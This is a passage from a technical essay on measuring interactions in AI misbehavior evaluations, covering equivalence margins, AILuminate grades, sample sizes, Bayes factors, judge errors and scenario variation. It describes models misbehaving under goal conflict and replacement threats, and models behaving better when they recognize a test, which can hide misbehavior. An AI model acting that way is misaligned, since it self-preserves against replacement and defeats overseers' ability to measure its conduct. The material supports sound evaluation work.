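An evaluator who cannot say which rate is acceptable may still be able to say that a rate is no worse than usual. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI systems, uses this approach in AILuminate, which measures how often chat models give harmful answers. The current version of the safety test, v1.0, covers 12 categories of hazard and has five grades:

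| Grade | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The reference combines the results of the two best-performing models with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists results for 15 systems, mostly from 2024. Four are rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent.

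In an experiment on interactions, the additive prediction can replace the reference. The band for "Good" would then allow a combined rate between 0.5 × 9 = 4.5% and 1.5 × 9 = 13.5%, which is a D within ±4.5 points. If the 9% is treated as exact, the invented experiment passes with p = 0.045. To account for the uncertainty in the 9%, the evaluator tests whether B − 1.5 × (G + T − N) is below zero. The estimate is 10 − 13.5 = −3.5 points with a standard error of 2.7, so p is 0.10 and the experiment fails.

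MLCommons did not design these boundaries as equivalence margins. A "Good" grade means to a buyer that a system is competitive with the reference, but MLCommons warns that the system is not necessarily free of risk. It also says the results are substantially uncertain, partly because the models that judge the answers make mistakes.

The result also depends heavily on the test. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models were rated Good or Very Good in normal use, but all the models tested did worse on prompts meant to get around their safeguards. MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark (v0.5) for such attacks, which measures how far each system falls below its own ordinary safety level.

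### Severity

Whether a given D is tolerable depends on the kind of misbehavior, because the margin is inversely proportional to the average damage per incident. Suppose an operator can accept $100,000 of extra damage a year from one million relevant situations. If the misbehavior is misfiling a message, which costs $10 to correct, she can tolerate 10,000 extra incidents, so her margin is 1 percentage point. If it is leaking a confidential file, at an average cost of $10,000, she can tolerate only ten, so her margin is 0.001 percentage points.

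Other industries set very low limits for their worst outcomes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most advanced AI systems more often use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things. These thresholds do not specify how often a model may misbehave.

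The published limits on rates take little account of severity. The Chinese standard has one 90% requirement for all 31 types of risk, so a model could meet it even if all its failures were of the worst type. AILuminate grades each hazard separately but on the same scale, so a model can still be graded "Good" with 1.4 times the reference rate of harmful answers, whether those answers are about defamation or weapons of mass destruction. An evaluator who studies several kinds of misbehavior should set a separate margin for each instead of pooling them.

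Severity can also affect how much evidence she requires. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. Before approving the model, the regulator needs a result that is at least 100 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. A test would need at least 915 prompts, with no harmful answers, to favor a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% this strongly.

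Here the costs determine how sure the regulator has to be, while the rates of 0.5% and 1% stay fixed. A margin instead depends on how much harm would be tolerable if D were exactly that large. An evaluator studying severe misbehavior may need both a narrower margin and a stricter test. With a 1% error rate instead of 5%, the invented experiment would fail the test even with a margin of ±5 points, because its p-value there is 0.026.

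### Combining points and ratios

A margin of 3 percentage points allows a much larger relative increase when the predicted rate is low. It allows a predicted rate of 40% to rise to 43%, which is hardly noticeable, but it also allows a rate of 0.1% to rise to 3.1%, which is 31 times as high.

A large ratio of actual to predicted misbehavior could matter a great deal in use, because the ratio may carry over from a test even when the rates do not. Suppose an operator expects 20 incidents a year, based on separate tests of the two conditions and her records of past use. If the combination makes misbehavior 31 times as common as predicted, which the test would still classify as a negligible interaction, she will have 620 incidents.

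A ratio alone has the opposite weakness. Allowing 1.5 times the predicted rate would let 40% rise to 60%, or 2,000 extra cases per 10,000 runs. The evaluator can avoid both problems by requiring D to pass an absolute and a relative limit:

| Predicted combined rate | Highest rate within 3 points | Highest rate within 1.5 times | Highest rate that meets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
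| 2% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| 9% | 12% | 13.5% | 12% |
| 40% | 43% | 60% | 43% |

The ratio limit is stricter than the 3-point margin only when the additive prediction is below 6%. The ratio compares the combined rate with the additive prediction, so using it does not require assuming that risk ratios multiply.

As in TOST, both tests have to succeed, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two. For the invented experiment, p is 0.17 for the 3-point margin and 0.10 for the ratio, so the overall p-value is 0.17.

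At extremely low rates, the ratio may be stricter than necessary. If the predicted rate is 10 cases per million runs, the ratio allows only five more. An operator who would ignore 20 extra cases per million at any baseline can add a floor, so that any smaller increase passes regardless of the ratio. Similarly, AILuminate rates a system Excellent if less than 0.1% of its answers are harmful, even if the reference does better. The floor also has to reflect severity, because 20 extra leaks of confidential files per million runs may be too many.

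### Who should set the margin?

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a wide margin. With a margin of ±5 points, it could report that the hypothetical experiment found no interaction large enough to matter. With ±3, it would have to do more runs or admit that the result is inconclusive.

A developer can also relax its own limit after setting it, as the LessWrong post describes. xAI wrote that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1 did not raise serious concerns because the company expected people to use the model for programming rather than as a general assistant. The post notes that the threshold made no exception for a model's intended use. xAI's reasoning may be sound, but it would be more convincing if the framework had included the exception before the test.

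Vague limits create the same opportunity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4% for how it sets its risk tolerance. The developer promises to reduce risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word, and it has no criteria for accepting the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The assessment calls for a maximum risk in each area, ideally stated as a probability and an amount of harm.

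A developer that controls the baseline can widen a margin even if someone else has fixed it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers increasingly judge risk relative to a baseline but choose different baselines. In the invented experiment, a limit of 1.5 times the additive prediction allows a combined rate of 13.5%. If the developer could use a competitor's rate of 20% as the baseline instead, the same multiplier would allow 30%.

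Kaur recommends that evaluators register the harms, target rates, sampling and decision rules before testing, and that independent bodies do the evaluation, because better methods alone cannot remove the conflict of interest. But independent evaluators lack necessary information that the developer has: how often its model meets each condition, how many incidents its monitoring catches, and what they cost to fix.

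The developer should therefore supply and document the figures on use, while a regulator or representatives of the people who would be harmed should decide how much harm is tolerable. The evaluator can then calculate the margin and register it with its inputs, so that anyone who doubts the number of relevant situations can recalculate the margin with a different one. The FDA's non-inferiority margins rely on a similar division of work between statisticians and clinicians.

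Government involvement does not guarantee independence. The organizations that drafted the Chinese standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which develop AI models. They know what is technically feasible, but they also have an interest in a limit their models can meet.

Some people will still disagree with the registered margin. The evaluator can make her results useful to them by publishing the smallest margin her data would have met, along with the verdict for the registered one. In the invented experiment, that smallest margin is 4.4 points, so a regulator who can tolerate at most 2 points would know that more runs are needed before relying on the result.

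## How many runs are needed, and what if misbehavior is rare?

The evaluator in the invented experiment needs more runs to meet a margin narrower than 4.4 points. Before starting, she can calculate how many from the margin, the power she wants and a rough guess at the four rates.

### Runs per cell for TOST

TOST passes if the estimate D̂ is at least 1.645 standard errors inside both ends of the margin, so it has to be within M − 1.645 × SE of zero. If the true D is zero, chance can push the estimate too far in either direction. For 80% power, this may happen in 20% of experiments. This share is called β. Both directions are equally likely, so each can account for half of β, or 10%. An estimate is more than 1.282 standard errors above the true value 10% of the time, so the evaluator needs

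M − 1.645 × SE = 1.282 × SE

SE² is V/n, where V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells. Solving for n gives

n = (z for 1 − α, plus z for 1 − β/2)² × V/M²

where α is the 5% level of each test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the same formula for two averages. In his table it differs from an exact calculation by at most two observations per group.

If D is zero, the rates are 2%, 6%, 5% and 9%, and V is 0.2054.

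| Margin | Runs per cell for 80% power | Runs per cell for 90% power | Fewest runs per cell at which TOST can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 704 | 890 | 223 |
| ±3 points | 1,955 | 2,470 | 618 |
| ±1 point | about 17,600 | about 22,200 | about 5,560 |

The whole experiment needs four times as many runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. With fewer runs than the last column shows, 1.645 standard errors exceed the margin, so even an estimate of exactly zero fails the equivalence test. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) gives an example with 180 observations where the test has zero power for every margin below 0.115.

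A one-sided margin test can fail in only one direction, so its sample-size formula uses β, while the TOST formula uses β/2. For a margin of 5 points, the one-sided test needs 508 runs per cell, and TOST needs 39% more. Researchers sometimes confuse the two formulas. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024) plans an equivalence trial between models and human experts, but its formula uses β instead of β/2. A researcher who plans TOST this way for 80% power gets only 60% if the true difference is zero.

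With the same V, using TOST to exclude an interaction as large as the margin takes about 9% more runs than using an ordinary two-sided test to detect one of that size. Equivalence studies need many runs mainly because the margins that matter are often small.

Running the same prompts in all four cells can save many runs. The researcher then replaces V with the variance of d, the interaction contrast for a single prompt. In the earlier example with 500 prompts, this variance was about 0.09, so a margin of ±3 would require 857 prompts, or 3,428 runs in total instead of 7,820.

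### When the true interaction is not zero

These figures assume perfect additivity. If D is really +1, the estimate tends to be closer to the upper end of the margin, and TOST fails more often. *Sample size calculation for the Andersen-Gill model comparing rates of recurrent events* (2020) gives a general power formula for equivalence tests. For an interaction it becomes

power = Φ((M − D)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((M + D)/SE − 1.645) − 1

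where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. If D is not zero, this has no exact solution for n, so a computer tries different numbers of runs until the power is high enough. For 80% power, the runs per cell are:

| True D | Margin ±5 | Margin ±3 | Margin ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 704 | 1,955 | about 17,600 |
| +1 point | 862 | about 3,300 | No number is enough |
| +2 points | 1,521 | about 13,700 | No number is enough |

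When D equals the margin, TOST passes at most 5% of the time, however many runs there are. When D is smaller, the number of runs needed depends largely on the distance between D and the margin. A study with 1,955 runs per cell and a margin of ±3 has only 59% power if D is +1. Exact additivity is unlikely, so it is safer to plan for a small interaction.

For a one-sided test, the number of runs needed also depends on the sign of D. *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2017) gives an example of a trial with a limit of 1.3 on the ratio of two event rates. If the true ratio is 1, the equivalence test needs 1,242 patients and the one-sided test needs 928. If the new treatment is about 5% better, the equivalence test needs 1,469 and the one-sided test only 668. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit on D would save runs in the same way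 if the true D were negative.

### Runs for the Bayesian methods

Kruschke's rule with a flat prior uses a 95% interval, so 1.96 replaces 1.645 in the TOST formula. For 80% power when D is zero, the rule needs 864 runs per cell for a ROPE of ±5 points and about 2,400 for ±3.

A Bayes factor for exactly zero usually needs far more. BF01 is highest when the estimate is exactly zero, where it equals √(1 + s²/SE²). Setting this equal to a target K and solving for n gives

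n = (K² − 1) × V/s²

With s = 5 points, reaching a BF01 of 3 takes at least 657 runs per cell, and reaching 10 takes about 8,100. With s = 20 points, reaching 10 takes only 508 runs per cell, because a vaguer alternative favors the null.

These are minimums, because the estimate is almost never exactly zero. *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* (Stefan, Gronau and colleagues, 2019) describes how to plan for a realistic result. The researcher assumes a true effect, simulates thousands of experiments of a given size and calculates the Bayes factor for each. The researcher then counts how many reach the target and how many give misleading evidence, meaning a large Bayes factor for the wrong hypothesis. For the invented experiment, a normal curve gives almost the same answer as simulation. If D is zero and s is 5, an 80% chance of a BF01 of at least 10 requires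 about 42,000 runs per cell, or 60 times as many as TOST needs at ±5.

### Why low rates make a fixed margin useless

V shrinks with the rates, so a test with a fixed margin needs fewer runs when misbehavior is rare. If all four rates are below 1%, fewer than 400 runs per cell give 80% power at ±3 points when D is zero. But D is the sum of the rates with both conditions and with neither, minus the sum of the other two rates, so it must lie between −2 and 2 points. Every possible interaction is therefore within the ±3 margin, and we learn nothing about D from passing the test.

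Suppose the rate is 0.1% with neither condition and with each alone, but 0.9% with both. The combination raises the rate ninefold, yet D is only +0.8 points. With 500 runs per cell, this interaction would pass TOST at ±3 points as negligible almost every time.

The same thing happens in medical trials when fewer patients than expected have heart attacks or other events. Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, looked at 48 comparisons that used a margin in percentage points. They converted each margin to a ratio, using the event rate the researchers had expected, and applied this ratio to the observed rate. The result changed in 11 comparisons, and in 10 of those the new treatment no longer passed. None of the 10 published conclusions included a warning about this.

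In one of these trials, CLASP IID, the researchers had expected events in 25% of the control group and allowed an increase of 15 points, to 1.6 times that rate. Only 4.8% of the control group had events, so the same ratio would have allowed 7.7%, an increase of 2.9 points. The upper limit for the actual increase was 5.1 points, so the trial passed with the original margin but would have failed with the rescaled one.

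Rates can also be higher than expected. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* (White, Quartagno and colleagues, 2025) describes an antibiotics trial in which researchers planned for treatment to fail in 5% of patients and set a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points. Partway through, the failure rate was about 12.5%, which cut the trial's power from 90% to below 60%. The researchers widened the margin to 7.5 points with the approval of the trial's oversight committees.

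White and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how the margin will depend on the control group's rate. In their example, the limit for the new treatment is 4% if the control rate is 1%, 10% if it is 5%, and 16% if it is 9%. This flexibility can raise the rate of false passes above the intended 2.5%, though it stays below 5%. The double limit of 3 points and 1.5 times the additive prediction is a rule of this kind.

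The ratio limit keeps the test meaningful at low rates, but it requires many more runs. At the invented rates, if D is zero, a one-sided test of whether the combined rate is below 1.5 times the prediction needs about 1,100 runs per cell for 80% power. If all four rates were a hundred times lower, it would need about 117,000 runs per cell.

A margin based on tolerable harm can be even more expensive. Suppose all four rates are near 0.01% and the operator can tolerate ten extra incidents in a million situations, so her margin is 0.001 points. V is about 0.0004, and TOST needs

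n = 8.56 × 0.0004/0.00001² ≈ 34 million runs per cell

or about 137 million in total. That is more than 200 times as many as in the whole study by Järviniemi and colleagues.

Sometimes the evaluator can avoid estimating D. If neither condition lowers the rate, D cannot be larger than the combined rate B, so it is enough to show that B is below the margin of 0.001%. She could show this with 95% confidence if she ran both conditions together about 300,000 times and saw no misbehavior. But this works only if misbehavior is much rarer than the margin. At a true rate of 0.01%, she should expect about 30 cases in 300,000 runs.

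### How much is a clean result worth?

Kaur calculates how far a test with no harmful answers should change an evaluator's beliefs. The calculation compares a higher harm rate with a lower one. The probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ for n prompts and a rate of p, so the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, observing no misbehavior is 77% as probable if the true rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. An evaluator who initially considered the two rates equally likely would still put the probability of the higher rate at about 44% after that result.

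The table gives the number of prompts, all without a harmful answer, that would favor half the stated rate over the rate itself.

| Higher rate | To favor the lower rate 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses the formula to find the misbehavior rate below which no feasible benchmark can certify safety through a clean result. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 prompts and wants a clean result to favor half that rate over the rate itself by at least 2 to 1, the boundary is ln 2/(100,000 × 0.5), or about 0.0014%. Requiring 100 to 1 raises it to about 0.009%.

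Even these figures are optimistic for planning, because they assume the model will give no harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 0.5% has only about a 10% chance of getting through 458 prompts without one, and about a 1% chance of getting through 915. An evaluator who wants a good chance of approving such a model has to allow some harmful answers and use more prompts.

The calculation also treats prompts as independent, although benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur calls this correction rough and recommends modeling the dependence directly.

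Kaur's paper is a July 2026 preprint, and its harm rates are assumed rather than measured. But the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and readers can check it by hand.

Better elicitation can help more than a larger benchmark. In Kaur's invented example, testers run a red-teaming campaign, adapting their attacks to the model's answers. The campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign favors safety by 9 to 1, as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without misbehavior at a rate of 0.1%. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each attack depends on earlier answers.

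Researchers who study interactions can likewise choose scenarios that provoke misbehavior more often, which makes large relative effects easier to detect. They then need a reason to believe the interaction would be similar in ordinary use.

### Stopping early

The evaluator may want to check the results as they come in and stop once they are clear. If she repeats TOST after each batch and stops as soon as it passes, she has several chances to pass by luck. Suppose D is exactly at the upper end of the margin and she checks five times, after equal batches large enough for either test to pass. She will wrongly declare equivalence about 13% of the time instead of 5%. *Informed Bayesian survival analysis* notes that if researchers monitor ordinary p-values continuously, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis approaches 100%.

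To prevent this, she has to fix the number of looks in advance and make each test stricter. The simplest correction for five looks is to test at 1% each time. At ±5 points, this raises the maximum from 704 to about 1,070 runs per cell for 80% power at the last look, though she may finish much sooner. Other corrections need fewer runs because they account for the data that successive looks share. She may also stop whenever equivalence has become unlikely, which lowers the power but cannot produce a false claim of equivalence.

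Many Bayesians say that Bayes factors need no such correction. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* compares the Bayes factor to a thermometer that researchers can read at any time. The same runs give the same Bayes factor whether the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance or stopped when she liked the result.

Stefan and colleagues show how to plan this kind of study by simulating many sequences of results to estimate how soon they will reach a Bayes factor such as 10 in either direction, and how often they will reach it in the wrong direction. Researchers usually also set a maximum sample size. The plan for *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception* set a maximum of 95 participants. In simulations that assumed no effect, 58.3% of studies reached a Bayes factor of 10 in favor of no effect, and another 27.7% reached 3 but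 not 10.

In the invented experiment, stopping early would mainly help to detect an interaction. With s = 5, an estimate of +5 points would favor an interaction by 10 to 1 after about 750 runs per cell. Equally strong evidence for no interaction would take at least about 8,100 runs per cell. An evaluator who can do only 5,000 would know from the start that she could not reach her threshold for no interaction.

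Simulations by Jeffrey Rouder are part of the case for letting researchers stop collecting data whenever they choose. He drew true effects from the prior, generated data and stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. Among simulated studies that ended with odds of 10 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about ten times as often as its rival, so the odds were accurate under this stopping rule.

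*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) points out that Rouder's result depends on drawing the effects from the prior. Many researchers use a default prior for convenience, without believing that it describes real effects. When de Heide and Grünwald fixed the true effect at one plausible value, the reported odds were somewhat inaccurate with a fixed sample size and much more inaccurate when sampling stopped early. Studies that stopped early overstated the evidence on average. De Heide and Grünwald concede that researchers whose priors represent their actual beliefs largely avoid this problem, and that stopping based on the Bayes factor can still work better than an ordinary p-value test.

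The evaluator chose the prior with s = 5 partly for convenience, so she should also check the error rates at particular values of D. If she required an interval Bayes factor above 3 after 500 runs per cell, she would call a true interaction of +5 points negligible 22% of the time. Stopping at any earlier look that passed could only raise that rate. She can keep it at 5% by simulating the whole stopping rule with D at the margin and raising the threshold as needed.

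A sequential evaluation can also choose which prompt to run next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate rate for each prompt in a benchmark. After every answer, the method chooses the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts exceed a given rate. On two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, it needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than cycling through all the prompts.

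The method gave no advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, when the threshold was a refusal rate of 95%. The model refused nearly all the prompts almost every time, so no small group of prompts needed extra runs more than the rest. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the method saved 54% to 84%. Evaluations of rare misbehavior may face the same difficulty, because most prompts will produce no misbehavior and only a very low threshold would separate them.

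Kher and colleagues assume a fixed set of independent prompts and count prompts instead of estimating an interaction. To compare two systems, they run each chosen prompt on both, so that differences in sampling are not mistaken for differences between the systems. An evaluator could adapt this to a 2×2 experiment by running each chosen prompt in all four cells. She would then have to give each prompt equal weight when averaging D, because pooling all the runs would give more weight to the prompts the method chose most often.

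## What can hide an interaction that exists?

Carelessness usually makes an effect harder to find, so in an equivalence test it can produce the result researchers want. Many errors push D toward zero, and more runs narrow the interval around that wrong value without correcting it, so the test passes more often.

### Conditions the model does not notice

A replacement threat buried in a long series of emails has no effect in runs where the model overlooks it. Suppose the model notices the threat in a share a of the runs that contain it and the conflict in a share c, independently of each other. In the cell with both conditions, it then notices both in only a × c of the runs, and the contrast shrinks by the same factor:

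observed D = a × c × (D if the model always noticed)

If both shares are 70%, each separate effect shrinks to 70% of its size, but the interaction shrinks to 49%. An interaction of +8 points would appear as +3.9. If the separate effects with full noticing were 4 and 3 points, as in the invented experiment, and each cell had 10,000 runs, TOST with a margin of ±5 points would classify this interaction as negligible 78% of the time. Clear separate effects therefore don't guarantee that the experiment could have detected an interaction.

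Psychologists use manipulation checks to test whether participants noticed what the experiment varied. An evaluator can do the same by copying each finished transcript and asking the model in the copy what its operators plan to do with the model. Asking during the run would draw the model's attention to the threat. She should decide beforehand what share of correct answers is high enough, then report the share in each cell. If both conditions reach 95%, the measured interaction will be about 90% of its true size.

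Dropping runs that fail the check is risky because the remaining runs may no longer be comparable across cells. Making the condition more prominent and starting again is safer. A correct answer also shows only that the model could find the threat when asked, and the threat may still have played no part in its decision. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to measure what models believe about action efficacy.

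### Positive controls

Drug regulators have the same problem when a company tries to show that a new drug works as well as an established one. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), its edition of an ICH guideline, points out that two treatments also look similar if neither worked in the trial. It defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial demonstrates assay sensitivity by finding a difference, so a trial that finds no important difference generally contains no proof that it could have detected one.

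ICH therefore asks for evidence that similar past trials regularly detected the established drug's effect, and that the new trial was run well enough to detect it too. Evidence from past trials is not always available. In depression and seasonal allergies, for example, drugs that doctors consider effective often fail to beat a placebo even in well-controlled trials.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that poor assay sensitivity makes treatments look more alike, which raises the risk of falsely finding them equivalent. Even random errors can have this effect. The most direct check is to add a placebo group and see whether the established drug beats the placebo by about as much as in earlier trials.

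For a claim about interactions, the corresponding check is a positive control, a pair of conditions known to interact. The evaluator could add one note telling the model to suppress a message if its ticket number ends in 00, 20, 40, 60 or 80, and another note giving the ticket number. Neither note has any effect alone. If the numbers are random and the model follows the rule, together they raise the suppression rate by about 5 points, which is her margin. With 500 runs per cell and a baseline of 2%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so her judge and analysis should detect this interaction. A control with a 50-point interaction would be much less informative, because even a poor experiment would detect it.

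This control tests the scoring and the statistics, but following an explicit rule is easier for a model than reacting to a threat. A more realistic control would pair a conflict and a threat that earlier experiments found to interact in similar models. Until researchers have established such a pair, the evaluator needs both the artificial control and the manipulation check.

### Errors by the judge

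Researchers often use a language model to judge whether each run contains misbehavior. The judge's sensitivity is the share of runs with misbehavior that it flags, and its specificity is the share of runs without misbehavior that it leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the rate that such a judge reports on average:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

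If the judge is equally accurate in all four cells, the last term is the same in each. D adds two cells and subtracts two, so this term cancels:

observed D = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true D

With a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%, the factor is 0.8, so a true interaction of 5 points appears as 4 and the margin has to shrink from ±5 to ±4. If the judge in the invented experiment had these error rates, the result would no longer pass, because p is 0.07 at ±4. The evaluator can instead keep the margin at ±5 and divide the estimate and its standard error by 0.8, which gives +1.25 points with a 90% interval from −3.0 to +5.5. This also fails, because the interval extends past +5.

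To measure the judge's accuracy, people have to label some of the runs themselves. With 100 labeled runs of each kind, the factor of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. At a margin of 5 points, that adds only 0.2 points of uncertainty, negligible beside 2.07. Finding 100 cases of misbehavior is difficult, though. Only about 6% of runs in this example contain any, so a random sample would need about 1,700 labels. Labeling only the runs that the judge flagged would not reveal the cases it missed.

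The correction by Lee and colleagues remains unbiased when the labeled runs come from a different distribution than the test runs. The evaluator can therefore label a set of runs in which misbehavior is much more common than in the test runs, as long as the judge is about equally accurate on both sets.

If the judge's accuracy differs between cells, the simple factor no longer applies. Suppose the true rates are 2%, 6%, 5% and 14%, so D is +5, and the judge never flags a clean run. It catches 90% of the misbehavior in the first three cells but only 65% in the fourth, which has both conditions, perhaps because those transcripts are longer and the model's excuses more elaborate. The observed rates are then 1.8%, 5.4%, 4.5% and 9.1%, and D appears to be +1. Different error rates could also make an interaction appear where none exists.

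The evaluator should therefore measure the judge's accuracy separately in each cell. She can also hide the conditions from the judge by showing it only what the model did. The FDA guideline gives similar advice for trials in which patients know their treatment: the person who assesses the outcome can often still be kept unaware of it.

Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence of accuracy, since both may miss the same cases. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested whether five open-weight models would help with harmful requests in seven areas. In a sample of 140 answers, two judge models agreed 95% of the time on whether the answer gave harmful help. Agreement ranged from 85% for elections to 100% for corruption and surveillance, which suggests that a judge's accuracy may depend on the subject.

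### Opposite interactions that cancel

If D is +8 points in half the scenarios and −8 in the other half, its average is zero. An equivalence test on the average can pass even though the interaction is large in every scenario.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar pattern for a single factor, the amount of irrelevant content in a scenario. More of it raised misbehavior in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's, and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. Someone who averaged over all developers could easily have concluded that this content does not matter. The researchers expected many interactions to average out too, which is a reason to examine models and scenarios separately before calling an interaction negligible.

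Averages also hide interactions when some scenarios cannot show any. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5 did not misbehave in 9 of the 11 environments, while Llama 3.3 70B misbehaved in all but 11 of 7,118 runs in one environment. If a scenario's cells are all at 0% or all at 100%, its D is zero, and including it pulls the average toward zero. The evaluator should report how many of her scenarios were at either extreme.

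She should also report how much D varies between scenarios. The observed values vary partly by chance, so she has to subtract that part:

variance of the true D ≈ variance of the observed D − SE²

Here SE is the standard error of D in one scenario. If the observed values have a standard deviation of 6.3 points and SE is 2.07, the true values have a standard deviation of about 6. If the true values also follow a normal curve with an average of +1, a quarter of scenarios have an interaction above +5, which an evaluator could not tell from the average alone.

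### Too few scenarios

The evaluator usually wants to draw a conclusion about a kind of scenario, not only the scenarios she wrote. Each scenario then provides one value of D, however many runs it contains. If D has a standard deviation of 6 points between scenarios, the mean of D over k scenarios has a standard error of 6/√k even with unlimited runs. The 90% interval extends more than 1.645 standard errors on each side of the mean because she has to estimate that standard deviation from few values.

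| Scenarios | 90% interval for the average D |
|---|---|
| 3 | estimate ± 10.1 points |
| 5 | estimate ± 5.7 points |
| 10 | estimate ± 3.5 points |
| 20 | estimate ± 2.3 points |

With five scenarios, TOST would usually fail to show equivalence within ±5 even if the estimate were zero. If the true average is zero, she needs about 14 scenarios for 80% power with a margin of ±5, and about 36 with a margin of ±3.

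She can easily miss this if she pools the runs and treats them as independent. Suppose the invented experiment used five scenarios, and the average D over all scenarios of that kind were +5. With 500 runs per cell in total, she would conclude from the pooled test that the interaction is negligible about 13% of the time instead of 5%. With 10,000 runs per cell, she would do so almost 40% of the time, because the calculated standard error shrinks while the differences between scenarios remain.

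Pooling is acceptable if she claims only that the average D is small in the five scenarios she tested, but readers will usually want to know more than that.

Bugaud accounted for part of this problem. Each model answered each harmful request three times, and the three answers tended to be alike, so Bugaud calculated intervals with a bootstrap that resampled pairs of a model and a scenario, keeping the three answers together. The intervals were about 1.4 times wider than if all the answers had been independent, which is roughly the width that half as many independent answers would give.

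Even these intervals may be too narrow for claims about new scenarios, because the bootstrap treats five models' answers to the same scenario as unrelated. Differences between scenarios within the same area accounted for 26% of the variation in compliance, and differences between models for 15%. To support a general claim about an interaction, a researcher should resample whole scenarios, keeping every model and all four cells for each scenario together.

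Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, writing that a more principled analysis would count each model's sensitivity in an environment as one data point, but would take many more environments than they could build. Their 11 environments come from six basic scenarios, and only six of those environments, from three basic scenarios, varied both goal conflict and threat. If D had a standard deviation of 6 points between basic scenarios, the study could estimate the average D only to within about 10 points, despite its many runs.

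### Random slopes

In a mixed (or hierarchical) model, a random intercept lets the baseline rate vary between scenarios, and a random slope lets an effect vary between them. For conclusions about D to generalize to new scenarios, the model needs a random slope for the interaction itself. A random intercept is not enough, because a high baseline raises the rates in all four cells and so largely cancels out of D.

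*The Importance of Random Slopes in Mixed Models for Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (Oberauer, 2022) reports five simulations of the effects of leaving out random slopes. Without them, Bayes factors often gave very strong evidence for an average effect that did not exist. Including the slopes largely removed this risk but made strong evidence for real effects harder to get. The article recommends starting with random slopes and removing them only if the data clearly show they are unnecessary.

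Those simulations concern false evidence for an effect, but omitting the random slope can also produce false evidence that there is no effect, because in both cases the analysis treats the data as more precise than they are. For example, if there are five scenarios with a standard deviation of 6 points and 10,000 runs per cell in total, and the estimate of D is exactly zero, BF01 with s = 5 is about 11 without the random slope. Including the slope lowers it to about 2, which is weak evidence.

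A researcher who includes random slopes has to choose whether "no interaction" means that D averages zero across scenarios or that D is zero in every scenario. Only the first meaning allows D to vary between scenarios, with positive and negative values cancelling out. An evaluator who wants to rely on separate tests in a new scenario needs D to be small in almost every scenario, so support for a zero average alone is not enough.

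### When the model recognizes the test

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, and a scenario with both conditions looks more like a test than a scenario with one, D comes out too low.

Suppose the model in the invented experiment recognizes the test in 10% of runs with neither condition, each condition doubles the odds of recognition, and the model never misbehaves in those runs. The observed rates then imply higher rates in the runs where it does not recognize the test:

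| Cell | Runs in which the model recognizes the test | Observed misbehavior rate | Rate in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 10% | 2% | 2.2% |
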